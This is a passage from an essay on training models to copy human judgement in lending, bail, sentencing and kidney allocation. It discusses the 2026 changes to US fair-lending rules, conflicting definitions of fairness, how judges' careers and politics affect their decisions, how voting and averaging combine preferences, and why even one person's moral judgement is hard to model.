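For almost 50 years, Regulation B recognised both. Under its "effects test", a lending practice could be illegal without intent to discriminate if it disproportionately harmed a protected group and the lender couldn't justify it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, removed the test in April 2026. According to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the agency now holds that ECOA doesn't recognise disparate impact, though intentional discrimination remains illegal.

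The change took effect on 21 July 2026, and two lawsuits are challenging it. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others filed the first in May. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, written arguments will continue until January 2027, and the case will probably reach the Supreme Court eventually. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the other suit in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

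Mortgages have separate protection under the Fair Housing Act. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), the CFPB's change is therefore likely to matter most for other credit, such as credit cards, personal loans and some small-business loans. Ruth's loan for a delivery van is probably one of these. The housing department, HUD, has also proposed removing its own disparate-impact rules and leaving the question to the courts. In August 2026 it extended the proposal to organisations that receive its funding (HUD, 2026).

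State law still applies, and states are moving in the other direction. Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and other fields, according to Smith (2026) in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule. The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block it, believing that the rule pushes lenders into race-conscious choices, as Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*.

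HUD similarly argues that an organisation that can be liable for unequal results has a reason to track those results by race and adjust its decisions to make them more equal, which may itself be intentional discrimination. This is a serious objection to requiring equal approval rates. It is a weaker objection to holding a lender liable for copying biased loan officers, because the lender can often fix the problem by training its model on repayment instead, without treating anyone differently by race. If the law prohibits only intentional discrimination, the lender has little reason to check whether its model has copied the officers' bias.

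### The choices that remain after predicting default

A lender that predicts default still has to set a cut-off. Ruth's second lender set its limit at a 10% risk of default because that was its own break-even point, and it did not count borrowers' interests. Suppose a repaid loan is worth $4,000 to the borrower and a default costs her $12,000. Adding these to the lender's gain of $2,000 and loss of $18,000 gives a total gain of $6,000 and a total loss of $30,000, which raises the break-even risk to 6,000/36,000, or about 17%. If a default instead costs the borrower $50,000 because she loses her home, the break-even risk falls to about 8%. So concern for borrowers can be a reason to lend more or to lend less.

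The lender must also decide how to define fairness between groups, and the common definitions conflict. Lee discusses two that are easy to measure. *Demographic parity* requires equal approval rates across groups. *Equalised opportunity* requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in each group. Many lenders would add that a score should mean the same thing for everyone, so that people with the same risk get the same decision.

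Suppose a lender has two new groups of 1,000 applicants each. In both, 90% of people with strong files would repay, as would 40% of people with weak files. Group C has 800 strong files and 200 weak ones, while group D has 200 strong and 800 weak. So 800 people in group C would repay and 500 in group D. In group C, the lender approves only the 800 strong files, so 720 of the 800 people who would repay (90%) get loans. It has three options for group D.

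| Policy for group D | People approved | Share of good borrowers approved | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cut-off as group C | 200 | 36% | 20 |
| Same approval rate as group C | 800 | 84% | 380 |
| Same chance for good borrowers as in group C | 875 | 90% | 425 |

None of the three policies satisfies all three ideas of fairness. Using the same cut-off for both groups refuses most of the good borrowers in group D because their files look weak. Either of the other policies helps them, but it also means lending to hundreds of people who will default, and approving weak files in group D while refusing equally weak ones in group C.

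Better data would help, since a lender that could identify every good borrower would approve all of them in both groups. It would then approve 800 people in group C and 500 in group D, so the approval rates would still differ. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in 2016 that the conflict is general. Except in special cases, such as perfect prediction or groups with equal repayment rates, a scoring system can't ensure that people with the same score repay at the same rate in both groups while also giving both groups' good borrowers the same average score and both groups' bad borrowers the same average score.

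Lee describes another definition, *counterfactual fairness*, under which a decision is fair if it would have been the same had the applicant belonged to a different group. The experiments with paired files test a simple version by changing the applicant's race and keeping the finances the same. But employers might have treated Ruth differently if she were of another race, so her income might also have been different. To apply the definition fully, someone would have to work out what her whole life would have been like, which can't be done from a loan file.

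Lee proposes that lenders compare several models, measuring how much each one widens access to credit and how much it harms minority groups. This makes the choice clearer, but someone still has to decide how to balance access against harm. A model that copies loan officers will reproduce whatever balance their past approvals reflect, without anyone having defended it.

### Should public opinion decide?

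A lender could ask people which policy they consider fair. In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (2019), Saxena, Huang and colleagues asked participants in online experiments to judge ways of dividing loan money between two applicants with different repayment rates. Participants tended to prefer dividing the money in proportion to those rates over splitting it equally or giving it all to the applicant with the higher rate. The results also showed some support for affirmative action.

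This preference is hard to turn into a lending policy. Lenders rarely have a fixed sum to divide between two people, and Ruth can't buy a van with half its price. Participants also weren't choosing between policies like those in the table above, where helping more good borrowers means hundreds more defaults. Someone who prefers proportional shares for two applicants might reject the closest equivalent policy for 2,000.

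Most people in the survey that Brookings described would rather have an algorithm than a person decide on a bank loan, but that preference doesn't tell us what the algorithm should aim at. A better survey would show people the consequences of each policy, including who would be refused and who would default. Their answers should carry some weight, because choosing between definitions of fairness isn't a technical question and a lender has a financial interest in the result. But the answers shouldn't settle the matter alone. If most respondents belonged to group A in the earlier example, they might be content with a stricter standard for group B, and their approval wouldn't make it fair to the 184 people who would have repaid.

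## Whose judgement would the machine copy?

A lender's survey can be unfair because of who answers it, and a court's files have a similar weakness. They record the decisions of whichever judges were on duty. The more judges disagree about similar cases, the more the files would have differed under other judges. Researchers can measure this disagreement where courts assign cases more or less at random.

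### Former prosecutors and police officers

In New York City, judges decide on bail at the arraignment, a defendant's first hearing. Researchers studied 69,059 arraignments held by 188 judges between January 2020 and June 2023 to find out whether a judge's earlier career affects bail decisions. They left out cases where the law required release, because the judge had no real choice. They counted a defendant as detained if the judge ordered jail or set bail, even if the defendant paid and went home.

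Shift schedules decide who hears a case, so judges with different careers should see similar defendants. The researchers checked this and found no sign that defendants' characteristics and charges predicted the career of the judge who heard the case.

They sorted the judges into four groups. Some had worked in law enforcement, as prosecutors or police officers. Others had worked in legal services, as public defenders or by representing people who couldn't afford a lawyer in matters such as housing. A few had done both, and the rest had done neither.

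Judges with no background in law enforcement or legal services detained 41% of defendants. After the researchers accounted for differences such as the charge and the defendant's criminal record, judges from law enforcement were 3.9 percentage points more likely to detain than that group. They were also 3.9 points more likely to set cash bail, and they set it about 32% higher. Judges from legal services did not differ significantly from judges with neither background, so former defenders don't seem to balance out former prosecutors. Since 84 of the 188 judges had some background in law enforcement, a machine trained on all 188 judges' decisions would pick up part of the extra strictness of those 84.

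A typical judge from law enforcement heard about 166 of these cases a year. Over a ten-year term, 3.9% of those cases is about 65 people whom a judge with neither background would have released. If they spent an average of 97 days in jail each, the total would be about 17 years and would cost the public $8.7 million. The jail time estimate is rougher than the count of people, because the 65 include anyone who paid bail at once and so spent little or no time in jail.

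The extra detentions were concentrated in violent felonies. For lesser charges on which judges could still detain people, a career in law enforcement made no significant difference to whether they did, though it was still associated with higher bail. The researchers suggest that judges have the most freedom in violent cases and the most to fear from the press if a release goes wrong. Jailing someone unnecessarily rarely makes the news, and judges who value a reputation for protecting the public may be especially sensitive to the risk of bad press from a release.

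The link between a career in law enforcement and strictness has two main explanations. *Selection* means that people who already favour punishment are more likely to become prosecutors or police officers, while *socialisation* means that the work changes their views. If the work made people steadily stricter, those who did it for longer should be stricter judges, but the researchers found no steady rise. Only judges with 20 or more years in law enforcement differed from those with one to four years, and the difference was modest. This favours selection, although socialisation could produce much the same data if the first few years on the job changed people's views permanently. Harris and Sen's research on federal sentencing fits socialisation better, because judges who had spent longer as public defenders gave more lenient sentences.

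The New York researchers had no data on whether defendants came back to court, so they couldn't tell which judges were right, or whether former prosecutors were better at predicting who would fail to return. The study by Angelova and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they are, because the most accurate judges in the mid-Atlantic city it covered were less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

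### Party and family

*Judicial Politics and Sentencing Decisions* (Cohen and Yang, 2019) suggests that judges appointed by Republican and Democratic presidents sentence differently. Cohen and Yang linked more than 500,000 federal defendants sentenced between 1999 and 2015 to about 1,400 judges, and used the party of the president who appointed each judge as a measure of the judge's politics. Because federal courts assign cases randomly within each district, they could compare judges who saw similar defendants.

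Black defendants received longer sentences than similar defendants of other races, and this gap was 3.0 months wider under Republican-appointed judges than under Democratic-appointed ones. That difference is 65% of the average racial gap. Women received shorter sentences than similar men, and this gap was 2.0 months wider under Republican appointees. The judges' race, sex or experience as prosecutors couldn't fully explain either result.

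The difference between Republican and Democratic appointees grew when judges gained more freedom. Until January 2005, federal guidelines set a narrow range for each sentence based on the offence and the defendant's record. The Supreme Court then made the guidelines advisory. Over the next few years, the difference between the two groups' racial gaps in sentencing doubled to 4.7 months. Cohen and Yang found that it grew because Democratic appointees reduced Black defendants' sentences relative to other defendants', not because Republican appointees became harsher.

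A machine trained on federal sentences would partly reflect who had won recent presidential elections. Cohen and Yang estimate that raising the share of Republican appointees by ten percentage points would widen the overall racial gap in sentencing by about 5%, and that a president can shift the share by more than 15 points in one term. When a judge retires, the current president appoints the next one, but a model trained on the old judge's decisions will keep applying them until somebody retrains it. This weakens the argument, which supporters of copying could make, that such a machine gives voters some influence.

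The evidence on judges' family lives is weaker. Glynn and Sen (2015), in *Identifying Judicial Empathy*, studied 224 federal appeals judges and 990 cases about women's rights, mostly job discrimination, from 1996 to 2002. Parents can choose how many children to have but usually not their sex, so comparing judges with the same number of children comes close to an experiment. Judges with at least one daughter voted for the women's side about 7 percentage points more often than judges with only sons. Republican appointees accounted for most of the effect. For comparison, the gap between the two parties' appointees was about 15 to 17 points.

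Having more than one daughter made no clear additional difference. Glynn and Sen take this as evidence against the idea that daughters lobby their fathers, because if they did, several daughters should have more effect than one. The result fits better with the idea that a judge learns from a daughter about problems he hadn't known women faced.

A similar finding about Congress did not hold up over a longer period. The economist Ebonya Washington reported in 2008 that legislators with daughters voted more liberally on women's issues. Green, Hyman-Metzger and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting a Natural Experiment*, confirmed this for the four congresses she studied. But across 20 congresses starting in 1981, they found that each extra daughter raised a legislator's score on women's issues by only 0.019, on a scale where the parties differed by about 0.65 in Washington's period. The 95% confidence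 interval ran from −0.010 to 0.049, so the true effect could be zero. Green and colleagues think the original result was mostly chance, and that natural experiments with striking results get published while the rest are forgotten.

This doesn't refute the finding about judges, who have different jobs and constraints. But Glynn and Sen's sample is small and their cases come mostly from the same years as Washington's votes, so the result needs testing on other years before anyone relies on it. Other evidence on judges' attitudes doesn't involve daughters. Ash et al. (2024) found in *Gender Attitudes in the Judiciary* that appeals judges whose writing showed more gender stereotyping voted more conservatively in gender cases and were more likely to reverse a lower court's decision if a woman had made it.

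### Combining people who disagree

Designers who want one machine to copy many people can average those people's judgements, hold a vote or choose a panel. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes a system for self-driving cars that combines averaging and voting. The researchers used about 18 million answers from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website.

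In their system, people first compare pairs of outcomes, such as hitting a barrier or hitting pedestrians. A program then fits weights to each person's choices, much as it would for Helen's kidney decisions, and averages everyone's weights into a single set. When the car faces a dilemma, it uses the averaged weights to score the outcomes and picks the one with the highest score. Averaging replaces a vote among 1.3 million models, which would take far too long in an emergency.

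The researchers compared the shortcut with a *Borda count*, a vote in which people rank all the options. With three options, a voter's first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none. The shortcut matched the Borda winner in 98.2% of test dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten.

Different voting rules can give different winners. Suppose 100 judges rank three options for a defendant.

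| Judges | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Release | Conditions | Cash bail |
| 40 | Cash bail | Conditions | Release |
| 15 | Conditions | Cash bail | Release |

Release has the most first choices, so a model trained to give the most common decision would release the defendant. But under the Borda count, conditions win with 115 points, against 95 for cash bail and 90 for release. This seems a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks conditions last. A court couldn't work out this result from its own files, though, because they record what each judge ordered but not the judge's second choice.

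Combining judgements can also produce a policy that nobody holds. Suppose a county has three courthouses with equal numbers of judges and similar defendants. All the judges set bail if a defendant has a warning sign they take seriously, but each courthouse ignores one of three signs. Judges at North ignore missed court dates because people fall ill. Judges at East ignore earlier convictions because the defendant has already served the sentence. Judges at South ignore pending charges because nobody has proved them. Suppose also that 300 defendants each have exactly one of these signs, with 100 defendants for each sign.

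| Who decides | Pending charge | Earlier conviction | Missed date | Number who must post bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | Bail | Bail | Release | 200 |
| East | Bail | Release | Bail | 200 |
| South | Release | Bail | Bail | 200 |
| Majority vote | Bail | Bail | Bail | 300 |
| Averaged weights | Release | Release | Release | 0 |

Each sign worries the judges at two out of three courthouses, so a majority vote sets bail for everyone, which is harsher than any judge in the county. A model that predicts judges' decisions without data on which courthouse heard each case would also set bail for everyone, because two thirds of the defendants with each sign had to post bail.

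The last row assumes that each judge gives one point to every sign she takes seriously and requires bail when a defendant has at least one point. Averaging the judges' weights gives each sign two thirds of a point, which isn't enough for bail, so everyone goes free. If the judges had required only half a point, no judge's decisions would have changed, but the averaged policy would have set bail for all 300.

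A panel avoids some of these problems by relying on a small group of people who know the work. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, to decide which organisations should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many compared up to 100 pairs, and the models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy. But somebody has to choose the panel, and in New York a panel of former prosecutors would give stricter answers than most other panels.

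People on a real panel also influence one another. Appeals court judges usually hear cases in groups of three, and Glynn and Sen cite research which found that one Democratic appointee may pull two Republican colleagues towards a more liberal ruling. A designer who modelled the three judges separately and then counted their votes would miss that influence.

### Does the minority ever win?

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined how averaging affects a minority. They imagined a population made up of a majority and a minority, with everyone in a group having the same weights. They asked how often the minority gets its way when the two groups disagree about which of two options is better.

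A minority of 30% might expect to win 30% of the disputes. Under averaging it wins fewer, even if everyone answers honestly. We can picture each group's weights as an arrow. The angle between the arrows shows how often the groups disagree, with 90 degrees meaning half of all possible pairs and 180 degrees meaning all of them. The averaged arrow lies between the two but closer to the majority's, and the minority's share of wins is

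(angle between the average and the majority) / (angle between the minority and the majority).

A 30% minority at 90 degrees to the majority wins about 23/90, or 26%, of the disputes between them. At 150 degrees, where the groups disagree about five pairs in six, it wins about 19/150, or 13%. So a minority wins a smaller share of the disputes the more its values differ from the majority's.

People can also exaggerate. If the minority overstates its view to pull the average its way, the majority can exaggerate in the other direction just enough to make the average match the majority's true weights. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever there is a stable outcome, in which neither group could do better by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. There is no stable outcome if the groups are close to equal in size and almost completely opposed.

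In theory, the minority does better under averaging than under voting. If the two groups voted on each dispute, the majority would win all of them, compared with 74% or 87% under honest averaging. But the minority may gain little in practice. With only two options, a Borda count is the same as a majority vote, so the 98.2% match on the Moral Machine data means that the averaged weights nearly always sided with the majority.

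Real groups are also less uniform than the ones in the model. Someone who is outvoted on whether to count missed court dates may be in the majority on whether to count pending charges. Feffer and colleagues say they assumed uniform groups only to simplify the analysis, and that variation within groups doesn't remove the problem. Losing is easier to accept when the majority changes from question to question, but that doesn't help people who are outvoted on most of the questions that matter to them.

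The result about exaggeration seems less worrying for court files than for surveys. Judges who ruled before anyone planned a model had no reason to distort their decisions to influence it. A judge who wanted to influence a future model would have to jail real people to do it, whereas a survey respondent can exaggerate without jailing anyone.

Legal limits offer the minority better protection. In Noothigattu and colleagues' design, the car uses the voters' preferences only when the law doesn't settle what to do, so a majority can't vote away a right that the law protects. But these limits protect people only from harms that the law already recognises. *What should AI see?* (2022) warns more generally that following the moral intuitions of the majority may lead to systematic discrimination against vulnerable minorities.

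Changing how the judgements are combined can also help, though using the median doesn't. Taking the median of each weight instead of the average stops any individual from gaining by lying. But if there are two groups and the members of each agree with one another, the median is always the larger group's value, so the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest.

*Random dictatorship*, in which the system picks one person at random and follows that person's judgement, does better. A 30% minority then prevails 30% of the time on average, and nobody gains by lying, because anyone's answers might be the ones that count. Critics object that this leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone who isn't picked. *Randomized Classifiers vs Human Decision-Makers* (Erdélyi, Erdélyi and Estivill-Castro, 2021) reports surveys in which people did not seem particularly concerned about machines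 making some decisions at random. That answers part of the objection, but people who are untroubled in a survey might still not accept being jailed because of a random draw.

New York's courts already do something similar. Shift schedules determine which judge hears Daniel's case, and that judge's view prevails. Judges with minority views therefore decide their share of cases, but similar defendants receive different treatment. A single model of the whole bench would remove this inconsistency, though it could also stop minority views from ever determining the outcome of a case.

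Feffer and colleagues want people with conflicting values to be able to discuss them as well as vote. They don't think a better formula would be enough, and they cite research suggesting that discussion and voting together can lead to better results than voting alone. Discussion takes time, and a minority can lose the argument as well as the vote, but its members at least get to give their reasons.

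### Mistakes and political differences

Noothigattu and colleagues expect that combining many people's judgements will cancel out much of the noise from careless or poorly informed answers. They also cite the argument that individuals' moral mistakes cancel out in the same way. This is plausible if people share a moral standard and err in different directions when applying it, but it makes little sense if their standards differ.

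Suppose two judges disagree about whether to jail Daniel because one puts his risk of missing court at 25% and the other at 55%. They disagree about a fact, and records of similar defendants can help settle it. If the records show a risk of 40%, both judges were wrong and should want the correction. Now suppose both accept the 40% figure, but one would jail anyone above 35% and the other only people above 60%. They disagree about how bad jail is compared with a missed court date, and no record of past cases can settle that. Averaging their cut-offs gives 47.5%, which neither judge has argued for.

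In both situations, the files show one judge who jails Daniel and one who releases him, so a model trained on the decisions alone can't distinguish a mistake from a difference in values. Data on outcomes can help separate the two. Kleinberg and colleagues' comparison of strict and lenient judges suggests that New York's judges disagreed about who was risky as well as how much risk to accept. Researchers could make the same comparison between judges with different careers. If former prosecutors jail more people but are no better at picking out those who would miss court, a model that predicts outcomes could correct their choice of defendants, though the court would still have to decide how many people to jail.

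Some stable differences should be neither averaged nor protected. The racial gap in sentencing was wider under Republican appointees, but a court shouldn't aim for the midpoint between the two parties' gaps. If race itself affects sentences, that influence should be removed entirely. The difference could also come partly from opposing views about how severely to punish certain crimes, since serious drug and violent offences accounted for most of it. Those views are open to legitimate political debate, so a court would need to separate their effect from the effect of race before deciding what to correct.

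Where judges differ over values, a court could model different groups of judges separately and report where the models' recommendations differ. A judge might then learn that the models of former prosecutors recommend bail for Daniel while most of the others recommend release. Judges might simply follow whichever group they already agreed with. But they would at least know that the case depends on a contested question, and if the same split kept appearing, legislators could debate where the cut-off should be. A single recommendation of $2,000 would not show that the judges had disagreed.

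## Why is even one person's moral judgement hard to model?

A court could avoid choosing between judges with different careers and politics by copying a single judge whom everyone respects, but it would need a model of how she decides. Researchers have tried to build such models of individuals, mostly from choices about kidney patients, and have run into difficulties that don't come from disagreement between people.

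### Thresholds and shortcuts

The model of Helen, the invented nurse, gives each fact about a patient a fixed weight and adds up the results. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public in 2024 to find out whether people decide this way. The participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee. They said which facts about patients should count, then explained their reasoning as they chose one patient from each of three pairs.

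Ten of the 20 interviewees treated facts in ways that fixed weights can't express. Some cared whether a patient had dependants but not how many, and one said the suffering would be enormous whether one child lost a parent or two did. Others ignored time on the waiting list until it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Suppose Helen does this too. She thinks six years on the list gives a patient a much stronger claim than four, but three years gives no stronger claim than one. Both gaps are two years, so a model with a single weight per year has to treat them alike and will get at least one of them wrong.

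A program can fit a curve for each fact instead, as Cousins and colleagues did. But curves aren't enough when one fact changes the importance of another. Some participants thought that dependent children mattered only if the children or the patient were young. Another participant gave waiting time more weight when the two patients were otherwise alike. A model that allows for every such link between two facts needs 15 extra weights for six facts and 190 for 20 facts. A survey of 60 questions is too short to estimate that many accurately.

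Other participants hardly weighed anything. One compared the years of life each patient would gain and looked at dependants only if the years were close. Several ignored small differences and then based their decision on a single fact. For one hard pair of patients, a participant chose the one who would live longer after the transplant, while another thought the pros and cons cancelled out and chose the one who had waited longer.

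Asking people to describe their own method doesn't solve the problem. When the interviewers showed participants five possible methods, many said that adding up weights came closest to theirs, but they couldn't put numbers on the weights. The reasons they had given while choosing revealed more about how they decided than this description did.

A program can choose as Helen does in easy pairs without thinking like her, but how she thinks matters in hard pairs and unfamiliar ones. Models with fixed weights already match about 90% of people's kidney choices. But the people in the interviews decided quickly when every fact they cared about favoured the same patient, and in such pairs adding up weights and following a rule lead to the same choice. In an unfamiliar pair, the program could go wrong. If no patient in Helen's survey had waited more than four years, the program would learn that she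 doesn't care about waiting time, and it would give no priority to a patient who had waited eight.

Designers can fix much of this. Keswani and colleagues suggest adding short interviews to surveys and combining rules with weights, so that the weights are used only when a person's rules don't settle the case. They warn that covering every situation might take an unmanageable number of rules. Still, designers can include a threshold in a model once they know that a person uses one.

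### The same question on another day

Training a program on Helen's answers assumes that she would give them again. Boerstler and colleagues tested this assumption by questioning the same people in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, they analysed responses from 52 people, who had each answered at least 300 questions about pairs of kidney patients. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, rearranged to make them harder to recognise.

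Three of the repeated pairs were easy, and people gave the same answer about 99% of the time. The other three divided the participants, and the average person gave their more usual answer to these between 86% and 88% of the time. Some people split their answers evenly on a hard pair, and only five of the 52 never changed an answer on any of the six. The percentages make people look steadier than they are, because someone who flipped a coin every time would still score at least 50%.

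Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. People took longer when they departed from their usual choice (for one pair, 13.7 seconds on average against 9.1). When a message asked them to confirm a choice on one of the repeated pairs, they went back less than 2% of the time. The number of differing facts doesn't explain the changes either, since one of the easy pairs differed in all five, just as the hard pairs did.

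The most likely explanation is that the hard pairs were close calls. Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each person's choices and found that people wavered more when the two patients' scores were closer. The method itself produces part of this link, because the answers to the repeated pairs helped to set the weights. But it also makes sense that people waver over close scores, and the formula for Helen's choices already allows for this. If she scores one patient 1.8 points above another, the formula gives her a 14% chance of choosing the lower-scoring one. A modeller can therefore accept that Helen's answers vary from day to day, as long as her weights stay the same.

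To see whether people's whole way of deciding had changed, the researchers trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. They did the same for an artificial participant, a program that always followed a fixed list of rules. The table shows the larger study's results for one of the two types of model they tried.

| Models compared | Pairs on which they agreed |
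|---|---|
| Artificial participant, different sessions | 88.6% |
| Same person, different sessions | 79.6% |
| Different people | 73.4% |

The artificial participant never changed its rules, but its models still disagreed on 11% of pairs because they had learned from only about 60 choices. Real people's models disagreed on 20%, which Boerstler and colleagues take as evidence that people changed how they decided. They may be right, but a person whose weights stayed constant and who wavered on close calls would also choose less consistently than the artificial participant.

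The table also seems to show that people agree with themselves hardly more than they agree with strangers, but a like-for-like comparison would probably show a wider gap. The researchers compared different people using models trained on all of each person's sessions. Those models should have contained less error than the single-session models used to compare people with themselves.

The simplest remedy is to ask each question several times and take the most common answer. If Helen gives her usual answer 86% of the time, a single reply will differ from it 14% of the time, but the majority of three replies will differ only about 5% of the time, assuming her lapses are independent. If she favours one patient only 60% of the time, three replies reduce the error from 40% to about 35%. Repetition therefore helps much more when people have a settled view than when they are close to undecided.

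Inconsistent answers cause problems for programs that choose each new question by how much the answer would reveal. The most revealing questions tend to be close calls, because they show where a person's choice switches from one patient to the other, but people also waver most on close calls. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* therefore advises designers to consider how much people's answers are likely to vary before using this method.

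Helen might also waver because she thinks the two patients have equal claims. Her view is then stable even though her answers vary, and a survey can record it by letting her ask for a coin flip. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients will still care which of them is chosen. If the hospital knows that Helen sees no difference between them, it can hold a lottery, which is fairer than relying on whichever patient she happened to click.

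The participants in these studies had nothing at stake, and doctors or kidney patients might answer more consistently. The same test would be harder to run on a judge, because she never hears exactly the same case twice.

### How the question changes the answer

Rewording a question can also change the answer, even when it logically shouldn't. For an experiment with online workers in *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues wrote four simple rules and collected 2,000 photographs or comments for each. Each rule listed three features, and an item broke the rule if it had any of them. For each item, 20 people who hadn't seen the rule said whether each feature was present. Another 20 read the rule and said whether the item broke it.

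The group that was asked only about the features found more violations than the other group. The two groups should have found the same number, because if a building bans large dogs and the photograph shows a large dog, the dog breaks the rule.

| Dataset | Features that break the rule | Extra violations when people judged features (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | A lot of bare skin; text or pictures; short shorts or skirt | Under 8 |
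| Meal | High sugar; a lot of fried food; too little fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 |
| Pet | Large; badly groomed; looks aggressive | 15 to 20 |
| Comment | Negative about race, religion or similar traits; threatening; obscene | Under 8 |

The two groups gave significantly different verdicts on 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals. The figure was 63% for meals whose features were open to dispute.

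One possible explanation is that people who knew the rule had more context. "A lot of bare skin" may mean something different in an office than at a party. So the researchers told a third group what the judgement was for, such as whether the clothes would suit an office or school, but didn't show them the rule. A significant gap remained. The order in which people gave their verdict and judged the features made no clear difference.

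Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they know they are accusing someone. Suppose a person thinks a wrongful accusation is c times as bad as a missed violation. She will report a violation only when her confidence that the rule was broken is greater than c/(1 + c). This threshold is 50% when both errors are equally bad and 67% when a wrongful accusation is twice as bad. In the second case, someone who is 60% sure that a dog counts as large would say yes to "Is it large?" but no to "Does it break the rule?"

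The researchers then trained models on each kind of label and tested them against people's verdicts on whether the rules were broken. Models trained on the features were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. Accuracy fell about as much as if the researchers had corrupted 20% to 40% of the training labels or thrown away 50% to 95% of the data.

A modeller can fix this by asking people the question the system will have to answer. This costs more than reusing labels collected for another purpose, but it needs no new technology. A system that copies a bail judge already has the right kind of labels, since the judge decided whether to release the defendant and knew what would follow. A county would repeat the mistake if it paid clerks to mark files for "unstable housing" or "history of violence" and then jailed anyone whose file had a mark. The clerks might have marked fewer files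 if they had known that each mark meant jail.

More lenient judgements aren't always better, though. Balagopalan and colleagues treat people's judgements of whether something breaks a rule as the correct labels, because those are what a system is supposed to copy. But a nutritionist might think the people who judged only the features were right about the school meals and the others were too reluctant to find fault. The difference between the two sets of labels doesn't show which set a school should use.

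A related problem appears in Keswani and colleagues' interviews. When asked how they had made their choices, many participants confused their own method with the one they would recommend to a hospital. Helen might make an exception for a patient who reminds her of her brother but not want hospitals to allow such exceptions. A survey has to make clear whether she should give her own decision or the policy she would recommend.

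### What experience teaches people to notice

McDowell (1979) argues in *Virtue and Reason* that no set of rules could capture a mature person's moral judgement. He begins with a kind person, who reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness. She needs more than a tendency to spare people's feelings, because sometimes respecting one person's right matters more than not upsetting another. So a kind person must also recognise what is fair, and the other virtues depend on one another in the same way. McDowell concludes that virtue is a single ability to see what a situation requires.

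He argues that anyone who tried to write this ability down as rules would eventually meet a case in which applying them mechanically seemed wrong. This could happen without her changing her mind, because the rules had never fully captured her view. Borrowing a phrase from Aristotle, he says the best generalisations about how to behave "hold only for the most part".

McDowell argues that moral judgement can be consistent without following a rule, even an unstated one. He uses an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a pupil told to keep adding 2 writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008. All his answers up to 1000 were correct, but no finite run of correct answers could guarantee that he would go on as other people do. We trust people to go on correctly because they share our sense of what counts as doing the same thing again. If even arithmetic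 depends on this shared sense, he concludes, moral judgement can depend on it too and still be rational.

On this view, experience teaches people which fact to notice. Someone who learns on her way to a party that a friend is in trouble sees the trouble as the fact that matters. McDowell adds that such a fact can *silence* other considerations instead of outweighing them. When a situation calls for courage, a truly courageous person doesn't count the danger as a reason to run away. A weighted model could imitate this by dropping a weight to zero when another fact is present. But somebody would have to know which facts silence which, and McDowell denies that anyone could rank people's concerns in advance for every situation.

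Philosophers writing about autonomous weapons have used this to argue that machines can't exercise moral judgement. A machine follows a program, they say, and a program has to spell out its instructions, but nobody can spell out moral judgement.

This is a serious objection to systems that consist only of written rules. It is much weaker against a program that learns from examples, because its designers write down a procedure for learning, not moral principles. The trained model may contain millions of numbers that nobody could express as a principle. McDowell himself describes moral education similarly. Someone shows the pupil what to do in a few cases, with some explanation of why, and the pupil then handles new cases alone.

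Groff and Symons (2023) argue in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?* that practical wisdom, which Aristotle thought a virtuous person needs, consists neither in following rules nor in generalising. If they are right, a better learning program still wouldn't be wise. But a court that wants to copy a judge needs a program whose decisions match hers, and a program might match most of them without being wise.

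A model that has matched a judge in 10,000 cases may still go wrong on a new kind of case, just as Wittgenstein's pupil goes wrong after reaching 1000. We have some reason to trust a new judge with an unfamiliar case, because she has grown up among people and shares most of their sense of which cases are alike. To decide whether to trust a model, the court has mainly its test results, which cover only the kinds of cases in the files. More varied data would make such failures rarer, but no amount of testing would rule them out.

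The premise that moral judgement can't be written down is also open to dispute. A rule can make a fact always count against someone without making it decisive. "Missing court counts against release" still applies to Daniel, who missed court because he was in hospital with his mother, but his reason can count for more. This reply defends moral rules but doesn't help a modeller much, because the rule doesn't specify how much each fact should count in a given case.

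Angelova and colleagues' study of bail judges suggested that some of what an experienced judge notices never reaches the model. A transcript or video of a hearing would contain far more than a list of nine factors. McDowell's argument implies only that nobody could write a complete set of rules beforehand for which parts will matter, not that a court can't record what the judge saw.

*Why machines cannot be moral* presents another argument from experience, drawn from the philosopher Raimond Gaita. It holds that a moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person, and that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of whoever makes it. A nurse who has sat with dying patients can say things about who should get a kidney that would sound hollow from a program trained on her choices. The argument seems a good reason to seek advice from people, but it is less persuasive about bail,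 where a defendant could fairly complain if the result depended on what kind of life the judge had led.

### People who have not made up their minds

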